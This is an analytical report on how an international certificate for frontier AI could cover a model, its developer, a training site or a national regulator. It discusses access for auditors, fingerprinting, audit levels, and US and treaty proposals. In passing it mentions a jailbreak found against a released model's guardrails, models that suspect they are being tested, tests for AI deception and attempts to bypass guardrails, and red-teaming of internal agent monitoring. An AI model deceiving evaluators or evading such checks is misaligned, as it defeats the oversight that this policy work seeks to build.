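# What an international AI certificate should cover: models, developers, training facilities or national regulators

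## What certification is and the four things it could cover

Certification is a formal statement by an independent body that something meets a stated standard. It is routine for factories, electrical goods and food suppliers. Since 2023, researchers have proposed it for frontier AI, meaning general-purpose models at or near the most capable level of their time. The proposals are often international, so that one country could rely on a finding about AI in another. Some heads of government are now interested too. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which the President of Finland published in September, asks UN members to explore an institution that could set standards and "enable verification".

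The proposals disagree about what the certificate would cover. Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and colleagues (2021), in *AI Certification*, call the thing being examined the "object of certification". For frontier AI, the four serious candidates are a single model, the developer that trains it, the data centre where it is trained, and a state's whole regulatory system. Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, for example, would certify states and leave companies to national regulators.

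A certification scheme needs the same parts whatever object it certifies. Someone writes a standard before the examination begins. An evaluator gathers evidence by testing, inspection or audit. The certifying body reviews the evidence, decides whether the object meets the standard and, if it does, issues a certificate. The certificate expires on a set date unless the evaluator repeats the work, and losing it must disadvantage the holder.

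The EU's AI Act, for example, lets a "notified body" (an independent assessor designated by a member state) certify a high-risk AI system for up to five years if the system falls under existing product law, or up to four if it is on the Act's own list of sensitive uses (European Commission, *Article 44*). Renewal requires a new assessment. If the system stops meeting the requirements, the notified body must suspend, withdraw or restrict the certificate unless the provider fixes the fault by a deadline. The body must give its reasons, and there must be an appeal procedure. These rules show how lawyers design a certificate but give less evidence of how one works in practice, because the EU postponed the dates for high-risk systems in a 2026 amending package. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards.

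The usual reason for certification is that outsiders cannot see what insiders can. Cihon and colleagues distinguish properties that show up only after many observations, such as bias, from "Potemkin attributes", which outsiders cannot detect at all. How thoroughly a developer tested a model before release is a Potemkin attribute, as is much of what a rival government would want to know about frontier AI.

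They also describe two ways a scheme can fail. The certificate may be false because the holder adopted the standard only on paper or misled the evaluator. Or the holder may meet the standard without bringing about what its designers wanted. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) raises the second problem from the engineering side. Even if inspectors confirm that a training run stayed under an agreed number of operations, or that a model scored below an agreed threshold on a risk test, someone still has to show that the limit is closely related to the danger.

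Cihon and colleagues recommend guarding against false certificates through continual reassessment, evaluators who collect their own evidence, and serious consequences for failing. There is some evidence that certification schemes can work. Studies of ISO 14001, a standard for environmental management, found that certified companies were more likely to have the practices in place, and that companies with the practices had better environmental records. But these are correlations, and they come from firms that need to satisfy customers, whose situation is very different from that of a government with a military rival.

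### Licences, accreditation and tests

A licence is permission to act. The nearest term in the standards vocabulary is "approval", which Electropedia's *approval* (2013) defines as permission from someone with authority to market or use a product, possibly for limited purposes or under conditions. Certification gives no such permission. According to ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international vocabulary for this field, the assurance in a certificate is not by itself a legal guarantee. Licences and certificates often go together, since a law can make a certificate a condition of a licence, and ISO notes that some industries require certification by law or contract. The separation is useful for an international body because it could certify a model without the power to permit or forbid its release, and each state would decide what followed from the certificate.

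An accreditation body examines a certifying body and attests that it is competent, impartial and consistent in a particular kind of work. For ordinary commerce, ISO's *How to become a certification body* says that certifying bodies can choose whether to seek accreditation, and that the accreditor is usually the national one in the country where the certificate is issued. This arrangement is awkward between rival countries, because a foreign government would have to trust the accreditor of the country it is worried about.

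The international system for getting round this is changing. The International Accreditation Forum (IAF), a worldwide association of accreditation bodies, ceased operations on 1 January 2026, and a notice on its *What is certification?* (2021) directs readers to a new organisation, Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) argues for extending the existing accreditation networks to AI. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) instead proposes an accreditation programme specifically for auditors of frontier AI, with an "auditor of auditors" above it that could revoke accreditation.

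A one-off test does less than any of these. ISO/IEC define testing as determining one or more characteristics of an object according to a procedure. For example, an evaluator might put 500 virology questions to a model and report that it answered 300 correctly. Certification adds a decision about whether 300 is too many and a commitment to check the model again after its next update.

### One case, four certificates

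In a hypothetical case, developer A trains a model, M, on 100,000 chips at site S in country X. Country Y, a rival of X, wants assurance that M will not cause a disaster. An international body offers Y one certificate, which could cover the model, the developer, the training site or X's national regulator.

| Certificate for | What Y learns | What Y still does not know |
|---|---|---|
| M, the model | The version of M that the evaluators examined met the agreed standard when they examined it. | Whether A is running other versions of M, or other models, that nobody has examined. |
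| A, the developer | A has sound procedures for assessing and containing dangerous models, and its staff follow them. | Whether those procedures caught everything M can do, and what other developers in X are up to. |
| S, the site | The chips that X declared are at S, and A used them for the work it declared. | What M is capable of, and whether X has more chips somewhere else. |
| X, the country | X has adequate rules for AI and a regulator that enforces them. | Whether M itself is safe, and whether X holds its own government's projects to the same rules. |

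The gaps in the right-hand column are realistic. Brundage and colleagues give several reasons why a correct finding about M could mislead Y about A. Developers keep many models at once, including test builds, versions for particular customers, and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. A can also change what M does without changing its weights (the numbers that training produced), by connecting it to a new tool or loosening a filter. And if the stored weights are poorly protected, a thief could run M without any of A's safeguards, even if the public product is well defended.

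A certificate for a developer would cover more than a certificate for a model, but a developer with good procedures can still release a bad model. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* recommends issuing two certificates from one standard, one for the company's management system and one for the product, which implies that neither can replace the other.

A certificate for S doesn't cover what happens outside the site. Baker and colleagues treat checking the declared uses of chips and ruling out undeclared ones as separate jobs, and an inspection of S does only the first. Scher and Thiergart (2024) warn in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that sites with around 5,000 chips each might jointly carry out a large training run. Twenty such sites would have as many chips as S. A certificate for X covers all of X's territory in theory, but Y gets no direct information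 about M and has to rely on X's regulator having examined it properly.

The standard vocabulary does not require a certificate to cover only one of the four. The objects that ISO/IEC list include products, processes, systems, installations and organisations, "or any combination thereof". States are not listed, though "system" is probably broad enough to include a regulatory system.

### What changes between rival states

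If A and Y's officials were in the same country, much of this would be easier. A regulator could order A to open its records, and a court could punish A for lying. No such authority exists over X and Y. The international body can enter S only if X allows it, and withdrawing a certificate has only the consequences that other states choose to impose.

Independence is also harder to achieve. ISO/IEC defines a third party as one that is independent of whoever provides the object and has no "user interest" in it. X's officials would struggle to meet the first condition in any assessment of A. Y's officials would probably fail the second, since the ISO/IEC vocabulary counts regulators who protect the public as interested parties. That leaves a body that belongs to neither country, though its staff would still have national ties.

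Secrecy is a problem for both sides. A does not want its methods to leak, and X does not want them to reach Y. The evaluators need to keep their tests secret, because a serious test of whether M can help someone make a pathogen contains dangerous material, and a developer who has seen the questions can train a model to pass. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) adds that verification might reveal previously unknown properties of a model and so give a rival a strategic advantage, although in many cases the parties can limit what the checking reveals. Scher and Thiergart discuss one technical remedy, a sealed environment on the chip that runs only code both sides have approved and shows neither side the other's data. They doubt that the chips of 2024 were secure enough to withstand a well-resourced state.

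That doubt reflects who Scher and Thiergart expect to cheat. A company that cuts corners at home is usually trying to save money or time, but they assume a government ready to spend billions of dollars on AI and possibly billions more on defeating the inspectors. They want verification to make violations much harder, for example by making a forbidden training run take more than 100 times as long, so that a three-month run would need more than 25 years. The simplest fraud, in which A shows the evaluators one model and deploys another, needs no such budget. They therefore count confirming that the evaluators have the right model among the main difficulties of any evaluation.

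It is debatable whether Y needs an international certificate. Scher and Thiergart allow that US domestic law might be enough, at least in the short term, if the United States kept its lead through export controls on chips and very tight security around model weights. It is far from certain that it could, and relying on US law would reassure the United States more than anyone else. A country in Y's position would still be relying on another government's word, and, as Trager and colleagues point out, the harms can cross borders.

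### Three tests for any certificate

The value to Y of a certificate for M, A, S or X depends first on the auditors' access and expertise. Brundage and colleagues set out four levels of audit for AI companies. An audit at the first level typically takes a few weeks and relies mainly on black-box access, which shows evaluators a model's inputs and outputs but not its internal workings. A second-level audit takes months and adds internal documents and interviews with staff. A third-level audit takes several years and includes white-box access, which covers the model's weights. The fourth level is a "treaty-grade" audit that can rule out deliberate deception. In January 2026 they judged that nobody could yet carry out an audit at the top two levels. Lower-level audits may catch mistakes but are less likely to catch fraud, which is Y's main worry.

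The skills needed differ, as well as the depth. Testing M takes machine-learning researchers and specialists in biology or computer security, counting the chips at S is closer to customs work, and assessing X's regulator takes people who have run a regulator themselves. Access can sometimes make up for missing technology. Scher and Thiergart think physical inspection of data centres can often replace devices that do not exist yet.

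A second test is how long the certificate stays true, which is different from how long it stays in force. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate finding about an AI system can become misleading in some respects "within days or weeks", while the AI Act allows certificates to stay in force for four or five years. The expiry date matters less than what would have to change for the finding to stop being true and whether anyone outside A would notice the change.

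The last question is whether rivals could accept the certificate. X has to let the evaluators in, and Y has to believe what they report, but the access that would persuade Y is the access X has most reason to refuse. If the evaluators see only what A chooses to show them, X has little to object to, but the report will do little to reassure Y. Y will also have developers and data centres of its own, and should expect them to face any inspection it demands at S.

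## Certifying individual models

No international body certifies frontier models yet, but the United States and China already examine some models before the public can use them. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department office formerly called the US AI Safety Institute, does most of these evaluations. CAISI had completed more than 40 by May 2026, including some of leading models that were still unreleased, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. China's 2023 rules require security assessments and official filing for public-facing generative AI services (Carvao, 2026, *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China's Model To Washington*), though the Chinese system is also used to control information.

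*Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed early design for a model certificate, borrowed the procedure the US Federal Aviation Administration uses to certify a type of aircraft. A developer would need permission before starting a large training run. During training, the regulator would write a list of requirements, the "certification basis", and the developer would plan experiments to meet each one. If the finished model passed, the regulator would issue a deployment card stating the conditions of legal use. The US government has since adopted the testing but not the permission requirement. A White House executive order of June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, sets up voluntary testing and states that it authorises no mandatory licensing.

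### Which models need a certificate

A certifying body can't test every model, so it needs a rule for which ones developers must submit. *International Agreements on AI Safety*, a review by Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), reports that most proposals for international agreements rely on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. More compute tends to produce a more capable model, and inspectors can count the physical chips that supply it. The EU's AI Act sets its threshold for general-purpose models with "systemic risk" at 10²⁵ FLOP. The international proposals in the review set the threshold for regulation between 10²¹ and 10²⁵ FLOP.

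That range is very wide. Suppose each of developer A's 100,000 chips performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. The training run for model M then passes 10²¹ FLOP after 25 seconds, 10²⁴ after about seven hours and 10²⁵ after just under three days. At the bottom of the range, the certifying body would examine models that nobody would call frontier.

Any compute threshold has to be revised over time, because better algorithms let developers train an equally capable model with less compute. Scholefield and colleagues cite one proposal to revise it as often as every couple of months. They also report disagreement about whether to count only the main training run or to add the compute spent on later improvements and on running the model.

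The American schemes of 2026 mostly define a frontier model by what it can do. Under the executive order, the Director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses a classified test of hacking ability to decide which models are "covered". *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, by Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis, would leave the choice of benchmarks to a new standards body. Senator Mark Warner's bill, the Secure AI Act, would cover any model or combination of models that "exhibits or could be modified to exhibit" high performance on seriously dangerous tasks, according to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026).

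A capability rule tracks the danger more closely, but someone has to test a model to find out whether it needs testing. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects to a classified rule because the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outsider can catch its mistakes. Country Y would be even worse off than an American critic, since it could not tell which of country X's models had escaped the rule, or why. An international body would probably do better to use a public compute threshold to decide which models A must submit, and short capability tests to excuse the harmless ones.

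### What the developer hands over

A could provide as little as an account on its service, through which the evaluators send questions and read answers. Warner's bill would instead require A to give the NSA M's weights and the configuration files, runtimes and software libraries needed to operate it. The NSA could then run M on its own computers.

The evaluators also need M both with and without its safeguards. If M refuses to help design a virus, they can't tell from the refusal whether M lacks the ability or its safeguards are blocking it. Developers therefore often give CAISI versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, according to NIST. The evaluators can measure what such a version can do, then attack the protected version to see how much of the same help they can extract.

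Another consideration is the software around the model, such as search tools, a place to run code, and a program that breaks a long job into steps. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a blueprint for federal law, would have CAISI assess capabilities, safeguards and the "resulting risk profile of the deployed system". A would therefore have to submit something close to the finished product. A's own test results would also be useful, because the evaluators could repeat a sample of the tests and spend the rest of their time on ones A had not thought of or had preferred not to run.

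### What black-box and white-box access reveal

With black-box access, evaluators learn only how a model responds to the prompts they try. Small changes in wording can alter its score considerably, so a poor result may only mean that the prompts were badly chosen. One clear success is enough to show that a model can do something dangerous, but failure in black-box tests is much weaker evidence that it cannot.

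Full white-box access includes the weights, the activations (the numbers M computes while producing an answer), the gradients (which show how changing the weights would change the output) and permission to fine-tune M (train it further). Fine-tuning is probably the most useful of these for certification, because it lets evaluators train away M's refusals and see what a thief or a hostile customer might get out of it. Activations may give clues about why M produced an answer, though research on using them to show that a model is safe is at an early stage. Grey-box access is anything between black-box and full white-box access.

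Frontier models often suspect that they are being tested, which makes good behaviour during a test weaker evidence of how they will behave afterwards.

White-box access also helps evaluators detect when a developer submits one model and deploys another. They can use the submitted model's weights to compute a digital fingerprint, which changes if any weight changes. They would still have to fingerprint the model running on the developer's servers and compare the two, so a single visit before release isn't enough.

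A will worry about theft. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy warn in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that an American body with early access to every leading developer's models would become one of the world's most valuable espionage targets. X would have even more reason to worry about an international body with staff from Y, and might insist that the evaluators work at A's offices and take nothing away.

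### The people who do the testing

The tests need several kinds of expert, and most of them have to know things that governments prefer to keep secret.

In biology, a high score on written questions doesn't show that a model can help an amateur make a weapon. Scholefield and colleagues describe a proposal by the researcher Luca Righetti for a more convincing test, a randomised trial in which non-experts attempt the work. The trial would need a laboratory, volunteers, and biologists who can choose a harmless task about as hard as the dangerous one, and it would be difficult to fit into a month.

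Cyber testing is easier to score, because an attack on a practice network either works or fails. It needs people who break into systems for a living, and the best of them may work for an intelligence agency. No established profession tests for loss of control, where a model escapes human direction. Hassabis suggests looking for signs of deception and for attempts by AI agents to bypass their safety guardrails. Machine-learning researchers would have to build situations that could reveal this behavior, and most people able to do so work for the companies under examination. The Institute for Security and Technology's commentary on OpenAI's blueprint says there are no agreed methods for measuring loss of control, or even cyber and biological capabilities.

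Evaluators from across the US government can join CAISI's tests, and a task force of specialists from several agencies gives regular feedback. OpenAI wants national security agencies to lend CAISI staff and data, and wants CAISI to have access to classified computers. Sexton (2026), in *Check Before Launch*, puts CAISI's budget at $15 million and argues for at least $100 million a year.

An international body would have more trouble borrowing, because security clearances are national. The review by Scholefield and colleagues cites a recommendation that private auditors run the black-box benchmark tests, while public auditors with clearances run the tests that need deeper access and concern critical risks. But X would see a virologist cleared by Y as a foreign official with weapons expertise. The review also reports an expectation that each country's AI safety institute may be able to run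 the most intrusive tests only on models developed at home. Other countries would then have to accept the results without repeating the tests, and Y would be relying on X's institute for the findings it cares about most.

### What the certificate could state

A certificate for an individual model can record specific test findings, but no evaluator can support a general claim that the model is safe. The UK's AI Security Institute wrote in 2024 that evaluations could not yet certify a system in the sense of giving confident assurance that it is safe. A certificate might instead state that a model, identified by its fingerprint, gave non-experts no significant help with a listed set of laboratory tasks when it ran with a named set of filters and no internet connection, in tests that ended on 1 March. It should also list the changes that would require a new test.

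A finding that M can't do something gives Y more assurance than a finding that its safeguards prevent it. If M lacks the knowledge to help with a pathogen, Y has little reason to worry if A loosens a filter or a thief copies the weights. Once M has the knowledge, Y has to rely on the safeguards, which are easier to change than the model. Righetti similarly argues that a model that fails a test of dangerous capability is probably safe in that respect, while a model that passes isn't necessarily dangerous.

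As models improve, it becomes harder to certify them on the grounds that they are unable to do harm. When the UK institute and the Centre for the Governance of AI published a template in 2024 for arguing that a model was safe to deploy, their example was a model unable to carry out serious cyberattacks. By 2026 leading models had real hacking ability. HSF Kramer's *License to model emerging US rules impact global access to frontier AI* (2026) describes Anthropic's Fable 5 as essentially its restricted model Mythos with guardrails added for public use. A certificate for Fable 5 would largely have certified those guardrails.

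Within days of the release, another company found a jailbreak, a way around those guardrails, and told officials who had taken no part in the earlier evaluations, according to Sexton. On 12 June the Commerce Department used its export control powers to forbid any foreign national from accessing the model and gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic disabled the model. The government later lifted the restriction without explaining what had changed. Sexton objects that no systematic evaluation preceded the order. A certifying body would have needed considerably longer than 90 minutes, but it could have retested the model against the new jailbreak and published its reasons for keeping or withdrawing the certificate.

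Some results will be inconclusive, and the standard has to specify whether these count for or against the developer. Righetti assumes that governments must show a model is dangerous before they intervene. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, whose proposals Scholefield and colleagues also review, would require the developer to provide positive evidence of safety, as other high-risk industries do. They concede that nobody can yet meet the ideal version of this requirement, which is to show how a model reaches its conclusions. Certification fits their approach better, since the certifying body can decline to issue a certificate. But if it declined whenever the evidence was incomplete, no frontier model would be certified.

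Nguyen and colleagues propose giving the public an unclassified rating, the developer fuller findings and the government classified details. Y would then see only the rating and have to trust that the evidence supports it.

### Who tests, for how long, and with what power

| Scheme or proposal | Who tests | When | Power to stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI agreements (May 2026) | CAISI, with staff from other agencies | Before and after release | None. Participation is voluntary. |
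| US executive order (June 2026) | Federal agencies, with the NSA deciding which models count | For up to 30 days before "trusted partners" get the model | None under the order. |
| OpenAI's blueprint (June 2026) | CAISI | Before public release, with a legal deadline | None. The developer may also release if CAISI misses the deadline. |
| Warner's bill (July 2026) | NSA | From at least 21 days before release | None, but fines of $100,000 a day or more for refusing access. |
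| Hassabis's proposal (July 2026) | A new standards body, with federal agencies and national laboratories | For up to 30 days before release | None at first. Later, models must pass to enter the US market. |
| Conditional AI Safety Treaty (2025) | National AI safety institutes | At intervals during development | States must pause development if the risk is unacceptable. |

CAISI made agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. Its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI date from 2024, and it has since renegotiated them, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*. A developer can withdraw from any of these agreements.

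The government finalised the rules under the executive order in August but had not released them a month later (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026). The NSA has a key role, and one of its senior officials wants access to "all" models (DiMolfetta, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*, 2026). In October it was still unclear whether the rules prevent developers from sharing their models with other governments (Conner, *The Many Open Questions*, 2026). If they do, no international body could test an American frontier model without the US government's consent.

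Formally, the US government can't block a release under any of these measures. The Center for American Progress argues that the Fable 5 order changed this in practice, because developers that have seen the government remove a rival's product are unlikely to regard testing as voluntary.

OpenAI and Hassabis disagree about what should follow a bad result. In OpenAI's plan, CAISI recommends changes, and the developer decides whether to release the model and publishes its response. The Institute for Security and Technology observes that, with a deadline of this kind, the requirement binds only as far as CAISI has the staff to keep up. Anthropic's plan, which followed eight days later, would let the government block or reverse a release after a failed test. Under Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, private verifiers would report an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary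 of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary could then suspend the model, even during development. Sexton objects that the Act doesn't require anyone to decide beforehand whether a model should be released.

An international body would not need the power to block releases, so if testing overran, A could release M uncertified, and Y would at least know that M had no certificate. But the body could not accept a rule that counts an unfinished test as a pass. King & Spalding note that Warner's bill doesn't specify what happens if the NSA needs more than 21 days, or how to settle a dispute over the results. Testers will face pressure to work quickly in any case. IBM's chief executive has called for reviews that take "a few days or a few weeks", according to Carvao.

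Of the six, only the treaty is international. Scholefield and colleagues propose it in the same paper as their review. It would apply to models above a compute threshold, which AI safety institutes would set and revise, perhaps adding other measures. These institutes or other public bodies would test each model during its development, with grey-box or white-box access. The states in the treaty would have to make sure that development paused unless the testers were convinced that the model posed no unacceptable risk from misuse, malfunction or loss of control. Accredited private auditors would separately examine the developer's security and management. Scholefield and colleagues want the treaty to cover military models, and say that both the United States and China must join.

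This treaty attaches consequences to the model audit that none of the American schemes attaches at the outset. It also relies on the audit more heavily than the paper thinks evaluations can justify, since the paper accepts that tests can't give complete confidence in a model's safety. The paper doesn't explain what would happen if one country's institute were convinced and another's were not. When it was written, China had no official national institute, although several Chinese organisations did similar work.

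The closest precedent is the joint testing by the American and British institutes, which examined OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before their release in 2024. Scholefield and colleagues take this as proof that public bodies in different countries can test models and share information. It is encouraging, but the two countries are close allies, neither institute could stop a release, and both developers had agreed to take part. Y could not expect such goodwill from X.

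### The case for testing the model itself

Of the four certificates, only the model certificate is based on an examination of the dangerous system itself. Even if the developer, the training facility and the national regulator all deserved their certificates, the model might still be able to take down a power grid. Someone has to test the model to find out whether it can.

Another advantage of testing between rivals is that both sides can repeat it. M's weights are a file, so teams from X and Y could run the same tests on the same copy, in the same room if necessary, and debate the results. Two inspectors who disagree about whether A's managers take safety seriously have no comparable evidence to re-examine. Testing also finds faults that people can fix. Carvao reports that CAISI has said its earlier work with Anthropic and OpenAI uncovered vulnerabilities that the companies later patched.

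Nguyen and colleagues advise against certifying a particular model at a particular time, because models change between measurements. They would certify processes and continuous monitoring instead. The fact that models change is a serious objection to relying on a model certificate alone, but tests are still necessary because continuous monitoring of a model has to include testing it.

### The tested model and the system in use

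A fingerprint of the weights won't reveal a change in the software around M. A could get M certified as a chatbot and then connect it to a system that writes programs, runs them, reads the error messages and tries again. OpenAI's answer is to assess systems as deployed and to set thresholds for when a later version needs a new evaluation. But A's business customers build their own systems around M, and the evaluators will never see most of them.

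Computing power at run time matters as much. Suppose M finds a working attack on some piece of software in 10% of attempts. A user who makes 50 independent attempts will get at least one success 99.5% of the time, because the chance of 50 failures in a row is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. Repeated attempts work well for hacking, where the user can quickly check whether an attack succeeded, but much less well for growing a pathogen, where each check takes laboratory time. A certificate that reported "10%" would be accurate but would badly mislead Y about what X could do with M and 100,000 chips. The evaluators should at least state how much computing power they allowed, and they should test with as much as they can, though X will always be able to use more.

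The problem is worse if A publishes M's weights, because anyone with suitable hardware can then fine-tune the model to remove its refusals or add knowledge that A left out. A certificate for such a model can't rely on safeguards, so the evaluators must make these changes themselves and report what the altered model can do. Warner's bill covers such models with the words "could be modified to exhibit". Withdrawal would also have little effect, because nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have downloaded. Commerce could shut off Fable 5 in an afternoon only because Anthropic controlled access to it.

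A might never release its most capable model, keeping it instead for its own research, including research on building the next one. Most of the American schemes would not require A to submit such a model. The executive order's 30-day period ends when the model is released to trusted partners, and Warner's bill applies when a model enters commerce. *Certified Safe* put unsanctioned use, such as use inside the company, first on its list of challenges.

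Several proposals would cover these models. OpenAI would add periodic independent assessments of powerful internal systems, and Nguyen and colleagues would include access to undeployed models in developers' funding agreements. The Conditional AI Safety Treaty starts testing during development, so it would cover M even if A decided not to release it. Each of these would help with a model that A discloses, but evaluators who only test what A brings them cannot discover a model that it has not disclosed.

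## Certifying developers and their safety processes

To certify developer A as a company, the evaluators would begin with a list of every model A has trained, is training or runs for its own staff, then examine how A decides what to do with them. Brundage and colleagues argue that the whole company should be the main unit of a frontier AI audit. They want auditors to examine a company's models, computing hardware and decision-making, partly because knowing who wrote a document, and under what pressure, helps an auditor judge how far to trust it.

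### What the evaluators examine

Most leading developers have published a safety framework, a set of rules for assessing dangerous capabilities and applying safeguards. An evaluator would look in a developer's framework for rules specific enough to check. A promise of "appropriate safeguards" commits the developer to very little, but an evaluator could check whether the developer follows a rule that nobody outside a named team may use a model until it passes a named test.

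It can be hard to tell whether a developer followed its safety rules, because many of them apply only once the developer judges that a model has reached a certain level of capability. For example, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July 2026 models was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

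Security covers A's research ideas and training computers as well as M's weights. According to Brundage and colleagues, thieves have taken AI research from at least two frontier companies, and there are probably more undisclosed cases. Some of the danger comes from employees. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a proposal for US law, would have developers protect the whole development environment against threats from inside the company as well as outside.

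A's staff may use M for months before the public does, so the evaluators also need to know who can run it, which of A's systems it can reach and who monitors its use. They would then pick a few incidents from A's log and trace when somebody noticed each one, whom they told and what A changed. Anthropic's proposal would require developers to report serious security incidents to a federal agency within 15 days, according to The Decoder. An empty log would be a bad sign, because in a company with thousands of employees it probably means that incidents are not being reported.

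Someone at A must also be able to stop a release. If the organisation chart gives a chief risk officer that power, the evaluators should find out whether the officer has ever used it. If A has released 20 models in three years without a delay, either every model was ready on time or the officer cannot stop a release in practice. Minutes of the release meetings would help the evaluators tell which.

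### From documents to resident examiners

Documents and interviews are the cheapest evidence to collect and the easiest for A to prepare. Interviews are more useful when the evaluators choose the interviewees and include people from the product and security teams, who may describe a different procedure from the one in the safety team's documents.

Records are harder to change after the fact than what people say in interviews. Suppose developer A's framework requires the head of safety to approve every release, and everyone interviewed agrees that this happens. The release log might show that model M went live at 11:00 and was approved at 16:00. Checklists, records of staff raising concerns, and logs of how A used its chips can also reveal differences between the framework and what A did, provided that A hands over the complete set or lets the evaluators choose the sample.

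Evaluators with access to A's systems can try to defeat the controls as well as read about them. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes a three-week exercise by two outside researchers, one from METR. They had access to OpenAI's internal code and documents, interviewed about a dozen staff and found gaps in the monitoring.

Resident examiners work at A throughout the year, so they can watch managers argue over a decision before it is made, and A cannot easily keep up a pretence for that long.

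### The argument for regulating companies

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that frontier AI law should apply to large developers rather than to particular models. The paper is about American regulation, but most of its reasons also apply to certificates.

One reason to certify developers is that training compute has become a poor guide to which models are dangerous. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. That September, OpenAI released o1, which it had trained to reason at length before answering, and a much smaller version called o1-mini. The smaller model almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold, yet it beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding, and coding skill matters for hacking. The threshold also ignored run-time computing power, on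 which such models rely heavily.

How to count the compute is open to argument. If A uses one model to write training data for another, someone has to decide whether the compute used to write the data counts. The same question arises when a training run crashes and restarts from a saved copy. Ball and Ramakrishnan worry that American states would settle such points differently and that developers would exploit the differences. X and Y would have even less reason to agree. A rule that referred directly to dangerous behaviour would avoid these counting problems, but it would reward A for not testing its models, because A would not have to declare deception it had never tested for.

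If a rule that applies to developers covers OpenAI, it covers o1-mini, whatever the model's size. This weakens the case for using a compute threshold alone to choose which of a developer's models to test. An evaluator with the developer's full list of models could pick out a small one that scores surprisingly well.

Their second reason is that many of the risks come from a company's conduct. A might guard a powerful algorithm so badly that a foreign government steals it, hire a saboteur without proper checks, or quietly abolish the internal body meant to prevent both. Testing M would reveal none of this, nor what A could do by combining models. A's best agent may lack information about pathogens that an older, weaker model has, and the two together could be more dangerous than either alone.

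Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI with banking and medicines. Drug law mostly regulates the individual drug, because what a manufacturer does after a pill leaves the factory rarely makes that pill riskier. Much of banking law applies to the bank itself, because a failure in its procedures can make a safe product dangerous overnight. While M runs on A's own servers, it resembles the bank's product. But if A publishes M's weights, M becomes more like the pill, and Y will learn little about what happens to the copies by examining A's managers.

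Some proponents of company-level oversight would keep model tests as part of a wider examination of the company. They also consider a hybrid in which training one sufficiently large model brings the whole company under the rules.

### Which developers count

Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest, as an example, covering any individual or entity that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They estimate that five to ten American firms are at the frontier. Spending changes more slowly than model design, non-specialists can understand it, and a high threshold exempts start-ups.

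The rule works less well for a small, efficient developer. Suppose A has to spend $1 billion to build a model that can help with a pathogen, and the cost of matching it falls by two-thirds each year. Two years later, developer B can build an equally dangerous model for about $110 million, far below the trigger. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that their approach would not be enough in such a world and say they have no very good answer. They argue that the companies at the frontier would still pose distinctive risks and need their own rules. That is reasonable, but Y has as much to fear from B's model as from A's.

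A developer might also split itself into subsidiaries that each spend $900 million, to stay under a spending threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that American courts already disregard such arrangements in bankruptcy, labour and banking law, and that with so few companies involved the split would be obvious.

No court could do the same to a government laboratory in X. If a ministry pays the researchers, a state utility supplies free electricity and a state-owned manufacturer provides chips below cost, the laboratory's accounts might show $300 million for work that would cost an American company $1.2 billion. X might also classify the whole budget. Even if X reported honestly, spending would be a poor trigger because X has no market price to report for much of what the laboratory uses.

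An international body would therefore need alternatives, which Ball and Ramakrishnan allow for in principle. It could cover any organisation, public or private, that spends more than $1 billion, has trained a model above a compute threshold or controls more than a set number of chips. B would still not be covered if it stayed below all three thresholds.

### How much assurance an audit gives

The four levels of audit in *Frontier AI Auditing* differ mainly in how much the auditors must rely on the company's own claims. The costs below are estimates by Brundage and colleagues, who describe them as very uncertain.

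| Level | Time and cost | Access | Likely to catch | Could miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | A few weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Black-box access to several versions of a model, with filters on and off; basic documents; some interviews | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documentation | Anything hidden on purpose; undisclosed models |
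| 2. Moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Grey-box access; internal safety documents; samples of logs; staff from several departments | Sloppy work; selective reporting of good results; rules that staff ignore | Problems outside the sample; secret training runs; skilled fraud |
| 3. High | Several years; several million dollars a year | White-box access to all models; detailed compute records; internal messages about safety; authority to examine anything | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Collusion between several parties; compromised monitoring or chips |
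| 4. Very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Also tamper-evident logs, unannounced inspections and several independent audit teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

At the first level, auditors might report that in three weeks they found no evidence that M can reliably assist with new kinds of cyberattack. At the second, they could report that they repeated a sample of A's tests, got the same results, and confirmed that A followed its release procedure for M. They would also check that the model they examined was the one A deployed.

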